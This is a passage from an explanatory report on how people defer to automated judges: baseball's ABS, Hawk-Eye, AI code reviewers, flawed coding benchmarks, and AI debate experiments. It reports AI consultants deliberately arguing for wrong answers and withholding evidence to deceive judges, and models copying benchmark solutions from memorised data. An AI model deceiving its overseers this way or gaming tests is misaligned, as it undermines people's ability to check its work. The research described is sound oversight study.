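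Major League Baseball introduced a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through an area over home plate called the strike zone, and a ball if it did not. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) decides. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds. The system overturned 54% of challenged calls in its first season, according to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026).

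Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed 4.1 million calls by 141 umpires from 2015 to August 2026, along with 8,447 challenges. They wanted to know whether umpires had moved the boundary of the zone they called or had become better at telling which side of it a pitch was on. In its basic form, their model gives the chance of a strike call as

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*d* + *α*)/*σ*)).

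Here *d* is how far inside the edge of the zone the pitch passed, and *α* is how far outside that edge the umpire's own boundary lies. The last term, *σ*, describes how gradually calls change from ball to strike around the umpire's boundary, so an umpire with sharper judgment has a smaller *σ*.

In 2026 the edge of the strike zone that umpires called moved inward, towards the automated zone, by more than the trend of the previous 11 seasons predicted. The sharpness of that edge stayed on trend. As in tennis, the effect differed between the two kinds of mistake. For the most common kind of fastball, the share of pitches just outside the zone that umpires called strikes fell from 41.9% to 25.0%, while the share of pitches just inside the zone that they called balls stayed at about 15%.

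It is hard to know how much of this was due to the prospect of review, because the league changed its official definition of the zone in the same year and every umpire came under the new system at once. Lee and colleagues measured all 12 seasons against one fixed zone and adjusted for the change in definition, but do not claim to have isolated a causal effect.

Single corrections had little lasting influence. After the system changed a called ball to a strike, the umpire was more likely to call strikes at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game than umpires whose challenged calls had stood (*p* = 0.014). When the system changed a strike to a ball, the effect was in the expected direction but not significant. Neither effect was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small one. Almog and colleagues also cite *Avoiding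 Being Caught*, a 2026 working paper by Michopoulos, Newberry and others, as evidence that umpires shift their thresholds within a game when the pressure from possible challenges is uneven.

Umpires may learn slowly because they get a distorted sample of feedback. They get a ruling only when a player suspects a mistake, so an umpire who judged herself by her challenged calls would think she was wrong more than half the time. Many mistakes also go unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team still had a challenge, the batting side used it about 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side 31% to 65%.

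Players who don't challenge a call do not necessarily agree with it. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first-inning at-bat in which Starling Marte did not challenge a called third strike with two runners on base, although public tracking data placed the pitch outside the strike zone. He may have misjudged the pitch or wanted to save the challenge for later. Lee and colleagues found that challenges followed the information available to players at the time more closely than the pitch's exact location. The number of challenges the team had left made less difference.

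### How far the reading can be trusted

Almog and colleagues treat Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth, as the men's tour does. The maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm, which is small compared with the 67 mm width of a ball but larger than the margin in some disputed calls. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, officials called a shot by Nadal out, but Hawk-Eye showed it in by 1 mm. His opponent, Roger Federer, was so sure the ball was out that he asked the umpire to have the machine turned off.

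Collins and Evans show how often an average error of 3.6 mm could produce wrong calls on close balls. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), their standard deviation is about 4.5 mm. If we also assume that only error across the line matters and that balls near the line are equally likely to land on either side, a ball that Hawk-Eye reads as 2 mm out was really in about one time in three. A ball read as 10 mm out was in about one time in 75. The chance that Federer was right about the 1 mm ball is about 41%.

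The bell curve is an assumption that probably overstates how often large errors occur. The International Tennis Federation's tests require every reading to be within 10 mm of the true position. A system with the assumed errors would have only about a 7% chance of meeting that standard on 100 test bounces. If Hawk-Eye met it, the one-in-75 figure is probably too high, but the test does little to rule out wrong calls on balls within a few millimetres of the line. The federation told Collins and Evans that it accepts wrong decisions on balls landing within 5 mm of the line's outer edge, and that only about a tenth of its 80 to 120 test bounces land that close.

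These errors also affect the study of officials. On the same assumptions, Hawk-Eye would place about 9% of the balls that landed within 20 mm of the line on the wrong side of it, so some of the officials' recorded mistakes were correct calls. If the system was equally accurate before and after review began, these errors make the comparison less precise but would not by themselves create a shift towards calling balls "in".

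Collins and Evans object mainly to the display, which shows a clean spot on or beside a line with no margin of error, so viewers can easily mistake it for a picture of what happened. They suggest drawing a circle of uncertainty around the ball or stating a level of confidence. They also note that broadcasts of the 2008 Australian Open showed no ordinary replay when Hawk-Eye had decided a call, so viewers had nothing to compare it with. Coverage of baseball gives a similar impression of certainty. Jacobs (2026), in *MLB's robot-assisted strike zone is exposing umpire errors in real time*, describes the system's decision as a "mathematical ruling that leaves no room for debate" and mentions two calls upheld by 0.1 inch (about 2.5 mm), which is less than Hawk-Eye's average error in tennis.

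People who disagree with the machine may also be wrong. Hawk-Eye's makers argue that a fast ball can touch the line, flatten and skid, and leave the ground well beyond it, so that it looks out to the eye and on an ordinary replay. But they claimed only that the Federer ball was likely 1 mm in, and conceded that they could not prove it.

A defender of Hawk-Eye can reply that a settled rule matters more in a game than the truth. Collins and Evans themselves raise this possibility, with an example from cricket. A batsman is out if the ball hits the wicket, which is three upright sticks with two small pieces of wood, called bails, resting on top. If the ball brushes the sticks and no bail falls, he is not out. Nobody complains that the bails are inaccurate, because the wicket only counts as hit if a bail falls. Tennis could likewise define "in" as whatever Hawk-Eye reads as in, and a player who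 lost a point on a 1 mm reading would then be unlucky rather than unfairly treated.

The reply works well for a game, but it depends on fairness more than consistency. Random error can give two identical bounces near the line different rulings, which is tolerable because neither player can predict or exploit the error. It would be much less tolerable if the errors favoured one style of play, or if something outside the game depended on where the ball actually landed.

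Making the machine the standard can also change the game. If officials had always called skidding balls out, a machine that calls them in effectively enlarges the court. Collins and Evans therefore recommend that such devices copy human judges' systematic errors. Baseball did something similar. According to Lee and colleagues, early versions of the automated strike zone followed the rulebook's three-dimensional zone more directly, and players found the calls unfamiliar. The league then switched to a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, to bring the rulings closer to what umpires had been calling. Most fans don't want the system to rule on every pitch. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that 47% prefer challenges, 30% prefer human umpires and 23% prefer full automation.

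### When no one is left to make the call

The men's tour at first kept Hawk-Eye off clay courts, where the ball leaves a visible mark that officials could already inspect to change a call. Lars Graf, one of the tour's most experienced officials, explained that the system "might not agree with the mark the umpire is pointing at", according to Almog and colleagues. By 2025, every event on the men's tour used automated line-calling, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025).

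Wimbledon replaced its line judges in 2025 with a system that calls every ball live, so there is no first human call to review, and silence means the ball was in. During a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, someone accidentally switched the system off on one side of Centre Court for a full game. It missed three calls, two of which the chair umpire made himself without knowing the system was off, according to the organisers' statement in Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*.

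The third came at four games all, when Kartal hit a ball well past the baseline on a point that would have given Pavlyuchenkova the game, but no call came. According to TNT Sports (2025), the umpire stopped play and spent about a minute on the phone with the line-calling team, while replays showed that the ball was out. He then ordered the players to replay the point. *Wimbledon says a call on a shot that landed out was missed* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that Wimbledon had scrapped its old procedure for reviewing replays. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the match.

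The system had given the umpire no judgment to adopt, so his decision shouldn't be treated as deference. He was following a procedure that had no good substitute for the missing reading. The organisers blamed human error, changed their processes and said they still had full confidence in the accuracy of the ball tracking. That confidence may be justified, but an average error of 3.6 mm covers only the bounces that the system measures.

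## AI code reviewers that can run the code

When a developer proposes a change to a program, known as a *pull request*, a colleague normally reads it before it goes into the product. Many developers now also have an AI model that reads the change and comments on any bugs it finds. If it makes no comment, the developer may take that as permission to go ahead, much as silence from Hawk-Eye, the line-calling system at Wimbledon, means that the ball was in. Tennis officials have to obey Hawk-Eye, but developers can usually ignore an AI comment, so their reactions are better evidence of deference. The newest AI reviewers can also run the program, which brings them close to ground truth about what it does.

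### Training a critic on planted bugs

OpenAI's early code critic, CriticGPT, could not run code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how researchers trained this GPT-4 model to critique code written by ChatGPT. The training required people to rate critiques, but a rater may be unable to verify an obscure complaint or may miss the same bug as the critic. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also tested the bugs on an existing AI critic, aiming for ones that it missed at least once in three attempts.

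The contractor then rated several critiques of the damaged code, partly on whether they mentioned the planted bug. The researchers used these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people will rate a critique, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The raters had ground truth only on whether a critique had found the planted bug, and they agreed with each other more on that question than on any other. They had to judge for themselves whether a critique's other complaints were real.

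Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, and over 80% of the time on planted bugs, which were closer to CriticGPT's training data. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the human critics did worse mainly because they made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

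The researchers also formed human-AI teams by giving contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own. But the teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT while inventing fewer. CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did, and a rater who believed an invented bug could mark down sound code. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments or left them unchanged but less often added their own, so they were more useful for removing its false claims than for finding bugs it had missed.

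People can also prefer a critique without being helped by it. In a separate experiment with programming-contest problems, contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions had passed the contest's tests, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task, since they had sampled many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but generated only one critique of each.

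### What running the code adds

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI later deployed as part of Codex, its coding system. Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the *diff* (the lines a change adds or removes) and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. The new reviewer can search the whole repository (all of the project's files) and run code.

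Suppose a developer changes a function so that it returns prices in pence instead of pounds. The diff may look sensible because the bug is in a payment file she didn't change, which still treats prices as pounds. An AI reviewer with access to the repository can look up every file that uses the function. If it can also run the program, it can place a test order for £20 and find that the program charges the customer £2,000.

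OpenAI asked people to grade AI reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

The grades are uncertain. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. She had also several times dismissed a comment on her own code as wrong, then found after an hour's investigation that the AI was right.

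Running a program shows what it does, but not what its users want it to do. If a shop's website gives free delivery on orders over £50, running the code won't reveal that the owner meant to include orders of exactly £50. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments on this problem, each with five planted bugs. Claude, Anthropic's model, found all five textbook errors, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, every time. When four models looked for bugs that depended on specialised knowledge, without a specification of what the code should do, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model.

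OpenAI uses different checkers for training and for deployment. When it trains a model to write code, the automated checker can use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the code is for. It can also be oversensitive, because catching errors matters more in training than avoiding false alarms. The reviewer that developers use has to work from incomplete instructions and may flag a deliberate choice as a bug. The training checker's access to extra information is therefore not evidence that the reviewer on a developer's pull request has the same information.

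### When a comment is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues judge whether a comment is worth a developer's attention with this formula:

*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(human verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm).

The two probabilities are that the comment is right and that it is wrong. The other quantities are what a correct comment would save, the effort a person needs to check the comment, and the damage a false alarm does.

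A review comment might flag a bug that would take five hours to repair after release. If checking the comment takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 30, a comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 150 − 15 − 15 = 120 minutes. A comment about a confusing variable name might save only ten minutes, so even with a 90% chance of being right, its average saving would be 9 − 15 − 3 = −9 minutes. The bug comment is worth showing if it has at least a 14% chance of being right, but the naming comment never is, because checking it takes longer than the ten minutes it could save. OpenAI chose to have its reviewer make fewer but more reliable comments, accepting that it would miss more bugs, because developers stop using a noisy tool.

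Whether developers should defer also depends on how long checking takes. If 90% of comments are right and acting on a wrong one creates five hours of work, a developer who accepts every comment without checking loses an average of 30 minutes per comment. A reliable 15-minute check would save time on average, but an hour-long investigation like Trębacz's would not. As the AI gets more accurate, it makes sense for developers to check less, and they will then catch fewer of its remaining errors.

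Extra AI output can also burden people other than its intended reader. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a tool that turned human reviewers' comments into suggested patches for the code's author. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the original code. Total review time rose by about 3%, although this could have been chance (*p* = 0.095). The team then hid the patches from reviewers unless they chose to open them.

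### What developers do with the comments

OpenAI's reviewer reads every pull request in the company, and by October 2025 it was also reading more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. According to Trębacz and colleagues, pull request authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Of its comments on human-written changes, 53% led to a code change, compared with 46% of those on changes written entirely by Codex.

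These figures show that developers find the comments useful enough to act on, but not how many comments are correct. Suppose that 70% are correct, and that developers act on 65% of the correct ones and 24% of the incorrect ones. They would act on 52.7% overall. Developers who chose 52.7% of the comments at random would produce the same figure, so it doesn't show whether developers can tell correct comments from incorrect ones. Reactions have a similar weakness, since an incorrect comment may look right to someone who hasn't spent an hour investigating it.

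Developers sometimes act on bad AI comments. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee described AI comments that made no sense but looked plausible enough that people changed their code and introduced problems.

AI coding agents also defer to AI reviewers. In an experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), GitHub Copilot reviewed five pull requests that needed no repair, and two AI models then responded to its comments. Each model made unnecessary edits in 12 of 15 runs. Code authors at OpenAI often use Codex to make the changes, and the Codex reviewer and code writer are the same underlying model. Some of the 52.7% in OpenAI's figures may therefore be a model responding to its own comments, with a person approving the result.

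An ignored comment isn't necessarily wrong, either. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 AI review comments on open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor, another coding tool, and 54.8% of those from Codex. (The paper gives conflicting dates for its data, so it is unclear which versions of the tools it covers.) The researchers then read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114, developers had accepted the AI's suggestion without marking it as resolved. They explained that the code was intentional in 112, and said that the suggestion was incorrect in only 67.

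The best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included replacement code they could apply directly. Such comments may be right more often, or developers may resolve them more often because they are easier to act on.

The gap between 53% and 46% is also hard to interpret. The AI's comments may be less accurate on AI-written code, or people may care less about code they didn't write. They may also understand it less well, which would make the AI's criticism harder to judge. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, while 26% said this happened less often.

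### How much silence is worth

Acceptance rates cover only the comments an AI reviewer makes, not the changes it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 10% of changes contain a serious bug, and that the reviewer catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of clean changes. In 1,000 changes, it flags 60 of the 100 with bugs and 45 of the 900 without. That leaves 895 unflagged changes, of which 40 still have a serious bug. This rate of about 4.5% is less than half the original 10%.

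The assumed catch rate of 60% may be too high. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the strongest AI reviewers found about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI tools raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The table applies these rates to the example, keeping the other assumptions the same. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmarks include problems that are not serious bugs.

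| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Bugs missed in 1,000 changes | Unflagged changes with a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Assumed in the example | 40 | 4.5% |
| 40% | AI tools on issues that human reviewers had raised | 60 | 6.6% |
| 33% | Strongest AI reviewers on known defects | 67 | 7.3% |
| 8.1% | Gemini Code Assist on known defects | 92 | 9.7% |

The last row is barely better than the 10% risk that a developer would assume without any review.

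The danger is that people will stop reading changes the AI doesn't flag. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 50 of 100 serious bugs. If she keeps reading everything alongside an AI that catches 60, and their errors are independent, only 20 get past both. If she reads only the changes the AI flags, 40 get through, which is still fewer than the 50 she would miss alone. But if the AI catches only a third of the bugs and she reads only what it flags, 67 get through, which is worse than working without it.

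Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as "a guarantee of safety". In her talk, Trębacz said that people had already started to rely on the reviewer for verification, though she thought the problem was not yet prominent. The paper reports that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes, but it gives no figures. Later fixes are better evidence than reactions because they depend on something going wrong, although they cover only the bugs that someone has found.

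Surveys suggest that many developers share the worry. Newman and colleagues found that 46% of respondents were concerned at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least that often. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse. Respondents described helpful ways to deal with most problems of AI review, such as giving the AI team-specific instructions, but none for over-reliance.

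In the same survey, 89% said they checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid or relevant. They may not check every comment, and checking comments gives little protection against bugs the AI missed. A developer can check a comment by inspecting the line of code it points to, but has to review the whole change again to see whether the AI missed anything.

These answers are self-reports, and people may not notice what they overlook. An experiment with 29 professional developers gives more direct evidence. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports that some reviews started with no help, some with a review by ChatGPT, and some with a simulated review that identified all the important issues. According to a later summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), developers who started from an AI review concentrated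 on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. An AI review that doesn't comment on part of a change can therefore discourage people from reading that part. The experiment was small and used a much older AI, but the effect does not depend on the AI being weak. A more accurate reviewer would leave fewer problems to overlook, but might also give people less reason to search for them.

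### When the tests are wrong

Developers often settle arguments about code by running tests, which are small programs that check whether the code produces the expected results. A test result depends on someone's judgment about what to expect, even though it looks more like a measurement than an opinion. Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 showed how often those judgments were wrong in some of the most widely used tests of AI coding ability.

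SWE-bench tests whether an AI can fix reported problems in open-source projects. The AI gets credit only if its code passes every test in a set it doesn't see. Some of these tests check the fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works. In 2024 OpenAI had experts screen 1,699 of the problems, with three experts per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

AI developers routinely quoted SWE-bench Verified scores when they released new models. OpenAI also used the scores to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its decisions about dangerous capabilities. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had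 not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

A review of 138 problems found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

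The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If all of them had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning drew on release notes from its training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or exact problem details for some tasks, so a high score was partly evidence of memorization.

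OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro to get a clearer signal, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

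For this second audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them by reading the repositories and running the tests, and a researcher made the final judgment on each, finding 200 broken. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view of the description, tests and official solution before seeing the AI's analysis. They could then consult that analysis before giving their final labels, and they marked 249 tasks as broken. Their count is therefore not fully independent of the AI's, and it covers only tasks the filter had flagged.

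*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it also counts tests that are too lenient, which make a task easier. The engineers reported lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Without those, their total falls from 34.1% to about 25%, close to the top of the audit's range.

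Lenient tests are harder to discover than strict ones because a task looks solved when its test accepts an incomplete fix, whereas capable models keep failing a task whose test rejects correct code, and someone may eventually investigate. The audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only problems that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most lenient tests. The later audit did look for them, but its AI-assisted process identified them in only 4.1% of tasks, less than half the share that the engineers identified.

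## Judges who must rely on an AI that has read a text they cannot see

In some experiments on scalable oversight, a person must answer a question about a short story she hasn't read, and everything she learns about it comes from advisers who have read it. These advisers may be arguing for the wrong answer. She can't check the story herself, whereas a developer who doubts an AI reviewer's comment can open the file.

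The judge, who must choose between two answers, works under one of two arrangements. In *consultancy*, she questions a single adviser, whom the researchers have told to argue for an answer they picked at random, so it is wrong half the time. In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's claims. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, hoping that it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie.

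A judge who always accepts or always rejects the consultant's answer will be right 50% of the time. To do better, she must follow honest consultants more often than dishonest ones. Consultancy therefore measures how far people follow an adviser who has real knowledge but may be dishonest.

### The first experiments

Early attempts to help people answer questions through debate failed. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people one argument for each answer. A sequel, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

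Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with the same kind of question in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They suggest two differences that may explain it. The earlier judges could skim the passage for 90 seconds, so they needed the advisers less, and the advisers faced at most one rebuttal. In the new experiment, judges saw only what the advisers quoted and could continue the session until they were satisfied. The 19 participants took turns as judges and advisers. Most were members of New York University's debate team, and six were researchers on the study. GPT-4 replaced the advisers in some sessions.

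*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only AI advisers. The main one, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The 21 judges, all paid annotators, made 953 judgments on 47 questions in the final test.

| Study | Advisers | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
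|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Consultancy still helped, since Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time with no adviser, though that figure comes from a separate test on other questions. The advantage of debate is well supported in their study but only just significant with human advisers (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for differences between judges).

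Judges did worst when a skilled consultant was lying. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If about half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted an honest consultant's answer about 88% of the time. Judges therefore had some ability to tell honest consultants from dishonest ones.

The pattern reversed when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, so they sided with it in fewer than half of the sessions. GPT-4 lied badly, and judges learned that asking about the other answer often exposed the lie. When it was honest, there was no lie to find, and some judges never stopped doubting it. Judges therefore under-relied on it, rejecting about a quarter of its correct answers. Khan and colleagues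 used more persuasive consultants, which were harder to catch, and attribute the low accuracy of consultancy to the ones arguing for wrong answers.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure the judges were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, while one who gives the right answer a 10% chance scores about −3.3. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. By this measure, judges would have done better to answer 50% at the start than to question a human consultant, even though they were right three times out of four. They were overconfident in debates as well, where judgments made with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

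Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every session, whereas Khan and colleagues gave no feedback once training was over. In the chatbot experiments, seeing the answers greatly changed how people treated an adviser with a record of errors. In these two studies, debate had the same advantage of 10 percentage points, although one used human advisers with feedback and the other used AI advisers without it. Feedback may matter less in this design because each consultant's honesty is decided at random, so the result of one session doesn't help judges predict the next.

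### What a verified quotation proves

In both studies advisers could quote from the story, and software checked whether the quoted words appeared in it. Khan and colleagues' program looked for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled each quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. Without such a check, they point out, an adviser could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not detect this.

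Verified quotations give the judge a small piece of ground truth. Thirteen of the 16 judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. When Khan and colleagues replaced the human judges with GPT-4 Turbo, it was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments seem to help the adviser defending the wrong answer.

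But a verified quotation proves only that the words appear in the story. A character may be lying when he speaks them, or the next page may reverse their meaning. Human consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters did, 5.8% on average against 3.5%, yet their judges were less accurate, because accuracy depended on who chose the passages.

When consultancy failed, it was usually because the judge had not gotten the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This contributed to 52% of wrong judgments in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies and 74% in Khan and colleagues' consultancies. A judge who asks for evidence against the consultant's answer and gets none can't tell whether the story contains none or the consultant is hiding it. Michael and colleagues' participants discussed this problem in their feedback sessions. Dishonest consultants learned that they could deny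 such evidence existed, and judges learned to ask for the lines around a quotation or for random passages, which would be harder for a consultant to prepare for.

Debates failed for other reasons. The honest debater had overlooked or misused important evidence in 46% of the wrong judgments in human debates, and had chosen quotations poorly in 67% of the wrong judgments in Khan and colleagues' AI debates. Judges were also at fault, having stopped a quarter of the mistaken human debates after one round, before either side could answer the other.

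### Choosing between two sets of true quotations

One of the stories, "The Cool War", is about a Russian spy named Pashkov who sells weapons to two Cuban agents. The judge has to decide whether Pashkov wanted to use them as scapegoats or wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The adviser arguing for the trouble answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The adviser arguing for the scapegoat answer quoted a later scene in which the arrested Cubans complain that a fat little Russian framed them. After these opening statements, the judge gave the scapegoat answer a 30% chance. Its defender then quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge noticed that this happened after the sale and that the opponent had not contested it, and finished at 99% for the scapegoat answer, which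 was correct.

All the quotations were genuine, so the judge had to ask how likely each one would be under each answer. Suppose Pashkov's remark is only twice as likely if he wants to trouble the Americans as if he is setting up scapegoats, because a man setting up scapegoats might say the same thing to win their confidence. Starting from even odds, the remark lowers the chance of the scapegoat answer to one in three. Suppose also that the planted invoice is 20 times as likely if the scapegoat answer is true. The odds are then 20 to 2 in favour of that answer, a probability of about 91%.

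In a consultancy on the same question, the only adviser was arguing for trouble. He repeatedly quoted the remark about disturbance. When the judge asked what a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer, the adviser mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice. He had typed out a passage in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but the judge never learned what Pashkov did with it. After eleven speeches, which included the story's opening and closing lines, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, but noted that the adviser could be hiding evidence. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate the contrast, so the transcripts are not typical.

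That suspicion was reasonable. A consultant arguing for trouble would leave out the invoice whether or not it was in the story, so his silence about it is no evidence, and the judge should stay at one in three. In a debate, silence can be evidence. Suppose that an adviser defending the scapegoat answer would find and quote a scene like this 80% of the time if that answer were right, and never if it were wrong. If he quotes no such scene, the probability that the answer is right falls from one in three to about 9%. Debate therefore gives the judge information about the parts of the story that nobody quotes, provided that the opponent is competent and has looked.

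### Beyond short stories

Judges know nothing about an obscure science-fiction story before they start, and in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates they began within five points of 50%. People who ask an AI about vaccines or the climate often already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people who accepted or doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 judged factual claims after a debate or a consultancy with AI advisers. Accuracy was still 4% to 10% higher with debate than with consultancy across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate was most helpful to people who accepted the consensus.

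Those people were also the most vulnerable to a single adviser. Their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant disagreed with their initial belief, but only from 61.3% to 59.5% when it agreed. These figures don't give a rate of over-reliance, because they divide consultants by whether they agreed with the judge, not by whether they were right. But the 13-point fall means that consultants who disagreed talked these judges out of correct answers much more often than they corrected wrong ones.

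Two studies from 2026 are less encouraging about how accurate judges can become. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take specialist knowledge to assess. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), but they were still wrong on about two questions in five. Because the study compared judges with their own earlier beliefs, the gain doesn't show that two advisers are better than one. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the *p*-value of 1.0 provides no statistical support for this.

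*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that judges' accuracy depended heavily on the case. They were right 72% of the time about a story called "Our Quarterback Is Missing" but only 29% of the time about "The Missing Briefcase". Judges who decided mainly on who had the opportunity were right 41% of the time, compared with 29% for those who went by how the characters behaved. No kind of reasoning protected judges from the biases under study.

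An average accuracy of 88% could hide a few questions like the one about the briefcase. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy in debates to 95–98% by pooling several judges' answers, weighted by confidence. But when most judges make the same mistake, pooling only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy may be an unfairly weak comparison for debate, because it makes the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, which real AI systems don't do on purpose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests AI judges, avoids what it calls "forced false advocacy" for this reason. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies people in *open consultancy*, where the adviser argues for the answer it believes is right.

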